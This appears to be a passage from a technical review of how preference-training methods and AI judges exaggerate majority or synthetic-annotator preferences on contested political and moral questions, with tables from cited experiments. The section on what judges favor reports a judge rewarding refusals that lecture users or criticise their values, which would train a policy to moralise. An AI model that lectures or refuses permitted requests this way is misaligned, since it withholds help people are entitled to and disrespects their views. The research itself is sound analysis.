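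The matched Llama model at β = 1 wrote responses averaging 254 tokens, compared with 108. Its entropy was also lower, 0.79 compared with 1.05, although the bonus is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold steers the model toward responses that were already probable. The experiment shows a closer match to the reward model on pairs of texts, but not a wider range of views, and it included no comparison with people's opinions.

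### Controlling variety separately

The KL penalty combines two quantities that developers might want to control separately. One is the policy's entropy. The other is its cross-entropy with the starting model, the average of −log s(y) over the responses the policy writes, which is high when it writes things the starting model would rarely write. KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight, in a method they call soft preference learning, which maximizes

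average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The best policy is then proportional to s(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF, and setting α to 1 makes the policy's odds equal the label odds, except for a weakened influence from the starting model. In the voting example with human labels, suppose the starting model gives each answer equal probability and β is 0.1. The probability of BOTH then falls from 96.6% under ordinary RLHF to 79.2% with α at 0.2 and 42.9% with α at 1.

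Developers more often add variety by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over each next token, but a single improbable token can derail the rest of the text. Soft preference learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, so the most probable response stays the most probable.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's dataset with a version of the method based on DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. They compared it with ordinary DPO sampled at various temperatures, using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They scored quality and variety with three measures each, and their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with temperature scaling alone on all nine pairings. On six, it also beat DPO combined with three common filters that discard improbable tokens. Quality still fell as variety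 rose, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality.

Only one of their tests directly concerned contested questions. Each model wrote 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. When α was twice β, the ratings for a typical statement varied more than under DPO. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced about as much variation, but its text was less coherent. Nobody compared the spread with a human survey, so the test shows that the method can produce more varied political answers, but not that the mix matches human opinion.

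Exaggerating the majority can also be useful. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, and Slocum and colleagues cite work attributing much of this to random error. When disagreement is error, a policy that nearly always follows the majority removes it, much as a vote would. On the boiling-point question, 98% of people pick the correct answer, so a policy that matched the labels would tell 2% of users that water boils at 90°C. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the optimal policy would almost never give the wrong answer.

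Their mathematics experiments point the same way. On the medium-difficulty grade-school problems, ordinary DPO got 9.0% of single attempts right and a soft preference model got 5.8%. On the hardest ones, where one success in 128 attempts was enough, the soft preference model solved 58.3% and DPO 48.8%. Variety helps when something else can pick out the right answer afterward, but nothing can do that on a contested question.

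The best amount of exaggeration therefore depends on why people disagree, which neither α nor β captures. Xiao and colleagues say that matching should apply only to prompts without a single correct answer, but their method cannot identify those prompts. Zhang and colleagues built detectors of divided pairs that could in principle identify them, though not yet reliably.

### Training without a separate reward model

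#### Direct preference optimization

DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the exaggeration. The labels set the margin inside the policy, and the policy's odds are again multiplied by the label odds raised to the power 1/β. Soft labels can make the margin finite, but they don't change the exponent.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this with minority opinions. They had GPT-3.5 turn questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions and each country's answers, into short dialogues with a response for each possible answer. The chosen opinions in their preference pairs followed the survey shares for the United States, Pakistan or South Africa, and the rejected opinions were random. They trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B.

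As DPO training went on, the margins rose on pairs where the chosen response expressed the most common opinion and fell further below zero on pairs where it expressed the least common one. Even a perfect fit has negative margins on minority pairs. If 60% of people choose BOTH over FOR, its margin is 0.41 on the majority's pairs and −0.41 on the minority's. The steady fall is more worrying, because it means the policy kept moving further from the minority's choices.

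Comparing the model's opinions with the survey is a more direct test. Yao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical. For Pythia, they measured it after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after training with their own method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization. (Its initials are the same as those of geometric DPO, an unrelated method.)

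| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Group Distributional Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO left the model more than twice as far from the survey as the supervised model, even though the preference pairs followed the survey shares. The proposed method avoids this by having the model first state an opinion, such as "somewhat good job", and then write a response that expresses it. One part of the loss pulls the probabilities of the stated opinions toward the survey shares. The other part is a DPO loss calculated separately for each stated opinion, so the preference pairs teach the model how to argue for a view without affecting how often it states that view.

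When Yao and colleagues trained with each part alone, the first part greatly narrowed the gap with the survey and the second did not. So the method keeps minority views because it uses known shares as a target. It needs those shares in advance and a separate model for each population. The responses also often failed to express the opinion the model had just stated. For the United States, GPT-4o judged that Pythia's response matched its stated opinion 58% of the time, compared with 47% under DPO.

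#### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also leave the starting model unchanged, draw n answers from it, and show the user the one with the highest reward. This procedure, called best-of-n, uses only the order of the scores, so a margin of 0.41 has the same effect as a margin of 3.89.

If the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three answers, the top-scoring one appears among four draws with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%. Human labels make BOTH the top-scoring answer, while synthetic labels make it FOR. Best-of-four uses only the ranking of the answers, so an inflated margin does no extra harm, but a margin with the wrong sign does as much harm as this method allows. That harm is limited because choosing among n draws can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. If the starting model argues for compulsory voting 1% of the time, best-of-four raises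 that to at most 4%.

#### A judge's verdict as the reward

Many recent recipes, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, use a model judge's output directly as the reward. A common way to train on this reward is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

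Standard GRPO also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the margin. In a group of two answers, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1 whether the scores differed by 0.41 or by 3.89. A judge with a slight preference then has the same effect on each update as one that is nearly certain, as long as its scores put the answers in the same order each time.

Agnihotri and Kapoor leave out this division so that their judge's probability keeps its scale. They also test whether a better-calibrated reward trains a better policy. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge, 75.5% with a conventional judge built on the same base model, and 76.9% with the answer key. Random rewards gave 72.8%. The calibrated judge had the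 lower calibration error, but the difference between the two judges' policies could be due to chance.

The paper explains that in 57% of the training groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. In the other groups, learning depends mostly on whether right answers score above wrong ones. That is good for mathematics, but it means that halving the calibration error improved the policy only a little. On a contested question, the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

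Even perfect calibration would not keep a policy's answers varied. Suppose a judge scored each answer to the voting question by the exact share of people who approve of it, say 60% for BOTH and 40% for each of the others. A policy that gave the three answers equally often would average about 47%, and one that always gave BOTH would average 60%. Maximizing average approval leads to always giving the most approved answer unless another term rewards variety.

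Some systems have the judge rank answers through pairwise comparisons. If each answer's reward were its Borda count, FOR would lead BOTH by 0.33 under the simulated annotator's verdicts, while BOTH would lead FOR by 0.10 under people's verdicts. The simulated gap is only about three times as large as the human one, compared with nearly ten times for the Bradley–Terry margins, but it still favors the answer people rank lower.

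Judges can also have more influence than developers intend when training combines them with mechanical checks. Raj and colleagues trained an experimental version of their model with 70% of prompts scored by a judge and 30% by exact checks. The training software discarded any checked group in which every answer passed or every answer failed, because it gave no signal. This removed 35–49% of the checked groups and none of the judged ones, so the actual mixture was about 80% judged and 20% checked. A judge can almost always score two answers differently, so a contested prompt would keep supplying signal long after the arithmetic prompts had stopped.

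The same project shows how further optimization against a judge affects qualities that the judge's score leaves out. The judge-trained model improved in knowledge, code and reasoning, but it no longer tended to answer reading questions with a short quotation, and its scores on four benchmarks fell by 24 to 38 points as a result. The team then moved the model's weights further in the direction that training had taken them, and the drop grew by about a third. Averaging the weights with those of the earlier model recovered 41% of the lost points. Training the model to imitate the earlier model's token probabilities recovered 84%, but made instruction following slightly worse.

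This was a loss of format, not of opinions. A policy could lose minority views the same way if a judge's verdicts left no room for them. A developer might be able to restore those views by this method, but only with a saved earlier version that still expressed them.

The scores used to train judges often come from narrow sources. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge on the median of several frontier models' scores for each criterion, to reduce noise from any one model. If three of five models give full credit and two give none, the median is full credit, so the disagreement is missing from the judge's training data.

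*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges in otherwise identical training runs on science questions. One was a small classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained on 500 responses labeled by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. The other was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its judgments. The policy trained with the classifier scored higher, 0.643 against 0.594, and the classifier used less than a tenth of the computing time. But GPT-4o also did the final scoring, so part of the gain may come from learning GPT-4o's preferences. On contested questions, this kind of evaluation would reward a policy for sharing GPT-4o's leanings.

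### Whether preserving variety can correct a wrong label

Matching and soft preference learning both take the reward as given. Xiao and colleagues define matching as agreement with the reward model and treat biased labels as a separate problem that better data collection should solve. The table shows the results of three methods on the voting example, each starting from an even split. Soft preference learning uses α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

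| Method | Labels | FOR | BOTH | AGAINST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | People | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Matching | Simulated annotator | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| Soft preference learning | People | 10.4% | 79.2% | 10.4% |
| Soft preference learning | Simulated annotator | practically 100% | about 1 in 280 million | practically 0% |
| Best of four | People | 9.9% | 80.2% | 9.9% |
| Best of four | Simulated annotator | 80.2% | 18.5% | 1.2% |

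Matching preserves the most variety when the labels come from people, but with labels from the simulated annotator it reproduces a 98% consensus that doesn't exist. Best-of-four does the least damage with the simulated labels, because it ignores the size of the margin and can multiply an answer's probability by at most four.

Matching can make a wrong label more harmful because it removes the influence of the starting model. If the starting model gives BOTH 90% of the time, ordinary training with β at 1 raises FOR to 73%, and matching raises it to 98%. Xiao and colleagues set out to eliminate the starting model's bias, but in this case only that bias favored BOTH, the answer most people prefer.

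A very large KL weight, β, limits the damage the way temperature scaling does. Xiao and colleagues note that dividing the reward by β can correct an overconfident reward model. In the example, a β of 9.6 shrinks the synthetic margin between FOR and BOTH to the size of the human one, and the policy still favors FOR, answering 47% FOR, 32% BOTH and 21% AGAINST. With the same β, a policy that started out giving the right and wrong boiling points equally often would still give the wrong one 40% of the time.

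Group Distributional Preference Optimization could correct the error because its survey shares contain information about people that the labels don't. A developer could use synthetic comparisons to teach the model how to argue for each position and a human poll to set how often it takes each one. For the voting question, the poll's first choices would be 40% FOR, 20% BOTH and 40% AGAINST, and the simulated annotator's 98% would no longer affect the mix.

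But most preference datasets don't record the opinion behind each choice. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring it with software that detects a text's stance. On synthetic comparisons, such software would label nearly every chosen response as arguing for compulsory voting, and the target shares calculated from those labels would repeat the false consensus.

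## How models behave on divisive prompts

The policies' behavior in the compulsory-voting example is predicted from invented percentages, but researchers have also studied real models on questions that divide people. Some studies measured which answers reward models score highly, some which answers model judges pick, and some what trained policies say. Results for one kind of model don't establish how the others behave, because a judge's verdicts may never be used in training, and a policy may not change as much as its reward model would push it to.

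### Which opinions reward models score highly

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on survey questions. A reward model can't write answers, so Yang used it to score each listed answer and converted the scores into an opinion distribution with the formula that Xiao and colleagues use for preference matching. A policy that followed the reward model's odds exactly would therefore give answers in the same distribution.

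Yang scored how closely these distributions matched people's answers, from 0 (no match) to 1 (identical). On PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations that includes participants' demographics, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the reward model Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's Pythia-7B. Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group.

A reward model can get a high alignment score merely because its preferences are weak. In the voting example, 40% of people put FOR first, 20% BOTH and 40% AGAINST. Scores fitted to the simulated annotator's labels put 98% on FOR, and their alignment with those first choices would be 0.41. Scores fitted correctly to human labels would get 0.79, but a reward model that gave all three answers the same score would get 0.87. Yang's range suggests that scores as lopsided as the simulated annotator's were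 not typical on PRISM, though an average can hide individual questions where they occurred. Yang did not compare reward models trained on human labels with ones trained on AI labels.

For each reward model, Yang ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely the model matched their answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, and the models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The models' rankings of income groups were very similar (0.91), but their rankings of citizens and non-citizens were almost unrelated (0.05).

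Yang gives this ranking more weight than the alignment scores and argues that reward models that rank responses the same way will train the same policy. This is true for best-of-n selection but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the reward margins also matters. Two reward models could also favor the same groups overall and still rank the answers to a particular question differently.

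Yang also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, in three formats. This could have been an easy way to restore some of the hidden context, but the effects were small, and most models matched a group's answers better without the description.

Those results date mainly from the third quarter of 2024. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 newer configurations on prompts that make a preference clear, such as a request for an explanation suited to teenagers. The best model picked the fitting response 70% of the time from two options and 49% of the time from four, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Newer reward models can therefore follow some preferences in the prompt, but the test covered style, such as formality and length, not opinions.

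Yang trained no policies on these reward models, and lists that as future work.

### What judges favor

On pairs where annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues' judge usually favored complying with a sensitive request over refusing it. It also favored some kinds of refusal over others. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of refusals on which annotators disagreed and counted how often the judge preferred a refusal with a given feature to one without it.

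| Feature of the refusal | Judge prefers it | Judge prefers the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States plainly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

Short, plain refusals did badly, while refusals that lectured the user did well. People disagreed about these pairs, so neither style is clearly better, but a policy trained on the verdicts would learn to lecture.

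When a request was ambiguous, the judge also consistently preferred responses that answered it over responses that asked the user what they meant. On a set of underspecified prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that it gave responses covering several possible readings an average of 8.48 on a ten-point scale, and responses asking for clarification 6.94. In WildBench, the benchmark they searched for prompts likely to divide people, they found six ambiguous prompts on which some model had asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost in five.

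This preference could counteract false consensus. A judge that rewards covering several readings of a request might also reward covering several sides of an argument, and so favor BOTH over FOR. Nobody has tested this, and an ambiguous request differs from a clash of values because the user can resolve the ambiguity by replying.

### What policies say before and after training

Comparing a base model, trained only to predict text, with its finished version shows the combined effect of all the later training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three pairs of open models, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. In one test, each model answered many times in free text as if it were a survey participant, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In the other, each model directly stated the share of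 people who would choose each option.

The table gives the error as total variation distance, which is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Guessing equal shares for every option gives an error of 0.271.

| Model | Playing participants, base | Playing participants, finished | Stating shares, base | Stating shares, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
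| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The finished models were much worse at playing participants, and worse than a guess of equal shares. Their answers repeated the same word pairs 8 to 14 times more than the base models' did, although the researchers had raised the sampling temperature to encourage variety. Yet two of the three were better than their base versions at stating the shares, and Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on that task, had an error of 0.142. A finished model can have fairly good information about how people divide without reflecting that division in its own answers. This suggests that developers who use simulated annotators could make a simple change and ask what share of people would prefer each response, instead of which response is better.

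The experiment is limited as evidence about policies because the models were role-playing survey participants rather than answering users, and all the questions were about the US economy. Grief-Albert and colleagues also leave open which stage of later training, such as supervised fine-tuning or preference training, narrowed the answers.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each training stage separately. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances most. After a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written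 examples, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the supporting share by 15. The example answers in WildChat were mostly neutral (72%), and those in Alpaca were mostly supportive (67%).

They then trained the fine-tuned models on preferences from either the AI-labeled UltraFeedback or the human-labeled HH-RLHF. They used three methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard way of training a policy on a reward model's scores; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. They conclude that preference training changed stances little or not at all with either dataset, but their figures for UltraFeedback support this less clearly. The table gives the change in the neutral share, in percentage points.

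| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. A drop of 24 points is small compared with the effect of fine-tuning on WildChat, but a user asking about climate change would notice it. The labels can't fully explain these changes, because the methods moved the models in different directions on the same data. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all the lost neutral answers became supportive, while with DPO, most of the lost neutral answers on immigration and climate change became opposing.

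The closest comparison of human and AI feedback comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who plot stances on abortion for a human-labeled dataset and an AI-labeled one and find them stable in each. The comparison is loose because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. A fair comparison would need human and AI labels for the same response pairs.

#### Evidence that arguments stay varied

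Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found that alignment training left the variety of models' arguments mostly intact. They compared five open model families before and after alignment on everyday moral dilemmas and on survey questions about issues such as crime and automation. Each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments per question, and GPT-4o tagged each argument with the values it appealed to, such as honesty or privacy. To measure variety, they pooled the arguments that appealed to each value and checked how much a standard compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more.

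Variety stayed about the same or fell slightly for most models on the survey questions, and changed little for any model on the moral dilemmas. Nair and Wang contrast this with earlier work that found a much larger loss of variety among responses to a single question, and suggest that alignment can preserve the nuanced perspectives associated with a value.

The study's result is compatible with policies becoming one-sided. The prompt asked for a fixed number of different arguments, so it required variety that an ordinary question doesn't. Pooling arguments across many scenarios also adds variety, because an argument about a friend who eats your food shares few words with one about a medical secret. Compression measures repeated wording, so ten differently worded arguments for compulsory voting would look as varied as five on each side. The study does show that aligned models can still produce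 a wide range of arguments when asked.

#### What current assistants say by default

A larger study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measured how people on each side of an issue react to current assistants' answers. Five models answered questions adapted from Reddit posts about 20 issues on which opinion is closely divided, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The 7,434 American participants gave their own position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they approved of it. The ratings convert to a scale from 0 to 1.

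The default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick got higher approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.72 against 0.60. Grok 4.1 was nearly even on average (0.61 against 0.60), but only because it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. On a few issues, such as school vouchers, most models' default answers got higher approval from conservatives.

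The study observed finished products, so it can't show whether the lean came from the original text, the example answers, the preference labels or the developers' instructions.

### From artificial labels to a policy's answers

Two experiments used artificial labels with a known slant to test how training on them changes a policy's answers to contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues ran one to find out why ordinary preference data had so little effect. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected responses usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. So the researchers had a language model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one that always labeled the supporting response as preferred and one that always labeled it as rejected.

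These labels are completely unanimous, and the result depended heavily on the training method. When support for immigration always won, the small Llama model drifted toward support by 0.53 under DPO, 0.15 under SimPO, and not at all under PPO. When opposition always won, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the model had rarely opposed immigration before training.

The PPO policy barely shifted even though its reward model learned from unanimous labels, which counts against the simplest version of the worry about false consensus. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shift to the KL penalty, and found larger shifts with a smaller KL weight. They found the reverse with DPO, where a smaller β produced smaller shifts. This is probably because β also scales each DPO update, so a short run with a small β changes the policy little.

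The other experiment took its labels from opinion surveys. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models with DPO. One model in each pair received feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two models chose different answers on 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences could be chance variation between training runs, but in all five runs for each model, the answers differed on average in the political direction of the feedback.

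The effect also spread beyond the topics in the training data. The Qwen models trained without any questions on one subject, such as economic policy, still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions about that subject, depending on the wording of the prompt. The spread was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

Törnberg and colleagues' labeling method itself creates a false consensus. Each simulated Democrat prefers the available answer that the most Democrats chose in the survey, and each simulated Republican prefers the one that the most Republicans chose. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. In an audience that is 90% Democratic, 54% of real people would prefer A, but 90% of the labels would. The log-odds are 0.16 for the people and 2.20 for the labels. The experiment therefore shows that exaggerated labels can change a policy's answers on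 new divisive questions, but it did not include a comparison model trained on the true shares.

In a smaller test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the amount of feedback but kept the audience and questions the same. With 10, 20 and 50 simulated users per question, the two models disagreed on 21%, 27% and 33% of new questions, even though the extra labels repeated the same opinions. Drawing all the feedback from the general population instead cut disagreement from 32% to 4%, but the two models could both be giving the same one-sided answer. The researchers ran each condition only once.

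Researchers have studied judges' verdicts, reward margins and policies' answers on divisive questions, but mostly in separate experiments. Bhatia and colleagues followed one set of AI labels, UltraFeedback, through a reward model and PPO to a policy's stances, but they did not compare the reward margins with agreement shares or the policy's stances with people's views.

No published study appears to have measured the margins produced by one set of a simulated annotator's verdicts on contested questions, then compared the resulting policy's answers with those of a policy trained on human labels for the same pairs. The argument that simulated annotators make policies one-sided therefore still relies on combining results from different models and datasets. The PPO result is a reason to expect the link between margins and the policy's answers to be weak in some training setups.

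### What a good answer would be

Even a complete experiment would not settle how a model should answer. Many researchers think it should convey the range of opinion, but they mean different things by this. Some want the model's answers to vary across conversations as opinion varies across people. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer could reinforce dominant narratives at the expense of minority views. Others want each answer to present the main views, an approach called Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable opinions.

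*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for the second aim. Both compare a model's answer with a list of the views that people hold or consider defensible. Coverage is the share of the listed views that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are on the list. If the list has three views and a model gives six, including those three, its coverage is 100% and its validity 50%. Without the validity measure, a model could look more pluralistic by making up positions. Both measures depend on who decided which views belong on the list.

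*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models covering more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Developers can train models directly to cover more viewpoints, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does, but the result is awkward to measure. The existing benchmark has a judge estimate whether a single user would feel represented by the whole response. Because the paper's models write answers meant for many users at once, the researchers had to change the judge's instructions.

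Stray and colleagues provide the best evidence that people accept balanced answers. They had GPT 5.4 argue each side of every issue and write a balanced answer, with one paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

| GPT 5.4's answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
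| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People's approval was about 6 points lower, on average, for a balanced answer than for one that agreed with them, and about 27 points lower for an answer that argued the other side. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that the two sides approve of most equally and that no other answer beats with both sides at once. The balanced answer met this definition on 60% of the issues, and no other kind did on more than 15%.

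Pairwise comparisons could miss much of the balanced answer's advantage over the liberal one in average approval. If most people picked the answer they approved of more, liberals would choose the liberal answer and conservatives would choose the balanced one. With equal numbers on each side, the verdicts would split about 50–50 and the reward margin would be near zero.

The opposing view rests on the fact that agreement doesn't make an answer correct. When a question divides people because many of them are wrong, a model that gives each view equal space would mislead whoever asked. Stray and colleagues accept this for factual questions, and their issues include whether to favor carbon taxes but not whether climate change is occurring. They suggest that an answer both sides must approve of will tend to be factual, since each side would object to the other's errors, but they did not test this.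 An answer could also win both sides' approval by leaving out facts that either would dislike.

Some people reject balance on questions of value too. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. The researchers attribute drops of this size to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". A person who believes a policy violates basic rights has no reason to think a paragraph in its favor improves the answer, and half the country disagreeing doesn't make that person wrong.

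Not every developer has to aim for neutrality. Stray and colleagues see good arguments for AI systems built for advocacy, and claim only that the public needs some widely used models that both sides trust. Zhang and colleagues defend developers who follow one consistent rule where people disagree, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should refuse. They recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general benchmarks, because a judge that always favors complying would penalize models that follow such a rule. On this view, a developer may have its model argue for compulsory voting, present both sides, or decline to discuss it, whatever the agreement share is.

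A developer can reasonably have a model take a side on a divisive question, but only if someone has decided that it should. A developer who chooses to argue for compulsory voting can give reasons, tell users, and reconsider when critics answer those reasons. The simulated annotator's 98% provides none of this, and it would be the same whether the company had debated the question for months or had never noticed it. Törnberg and colleagues make a similar point about user feedback. Pooling it still leaves open whose preferences count and when to protect a minority, and they argue that developers should not leave those choices to market share or engineering convenience.

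To choose a stance, a developer also has to know that a question is contested, and the synthetic labels alone don't show this. Once the developer has identified the contested questions, using human votes or a detector trained on them, it needs a written policy for each kind of question and a check that the trained model follows it. If the policy is to present both sides, a margin of 3.89 in favor of FOR over BOTH is an error, even if everyone at the company favors compulsory voting.
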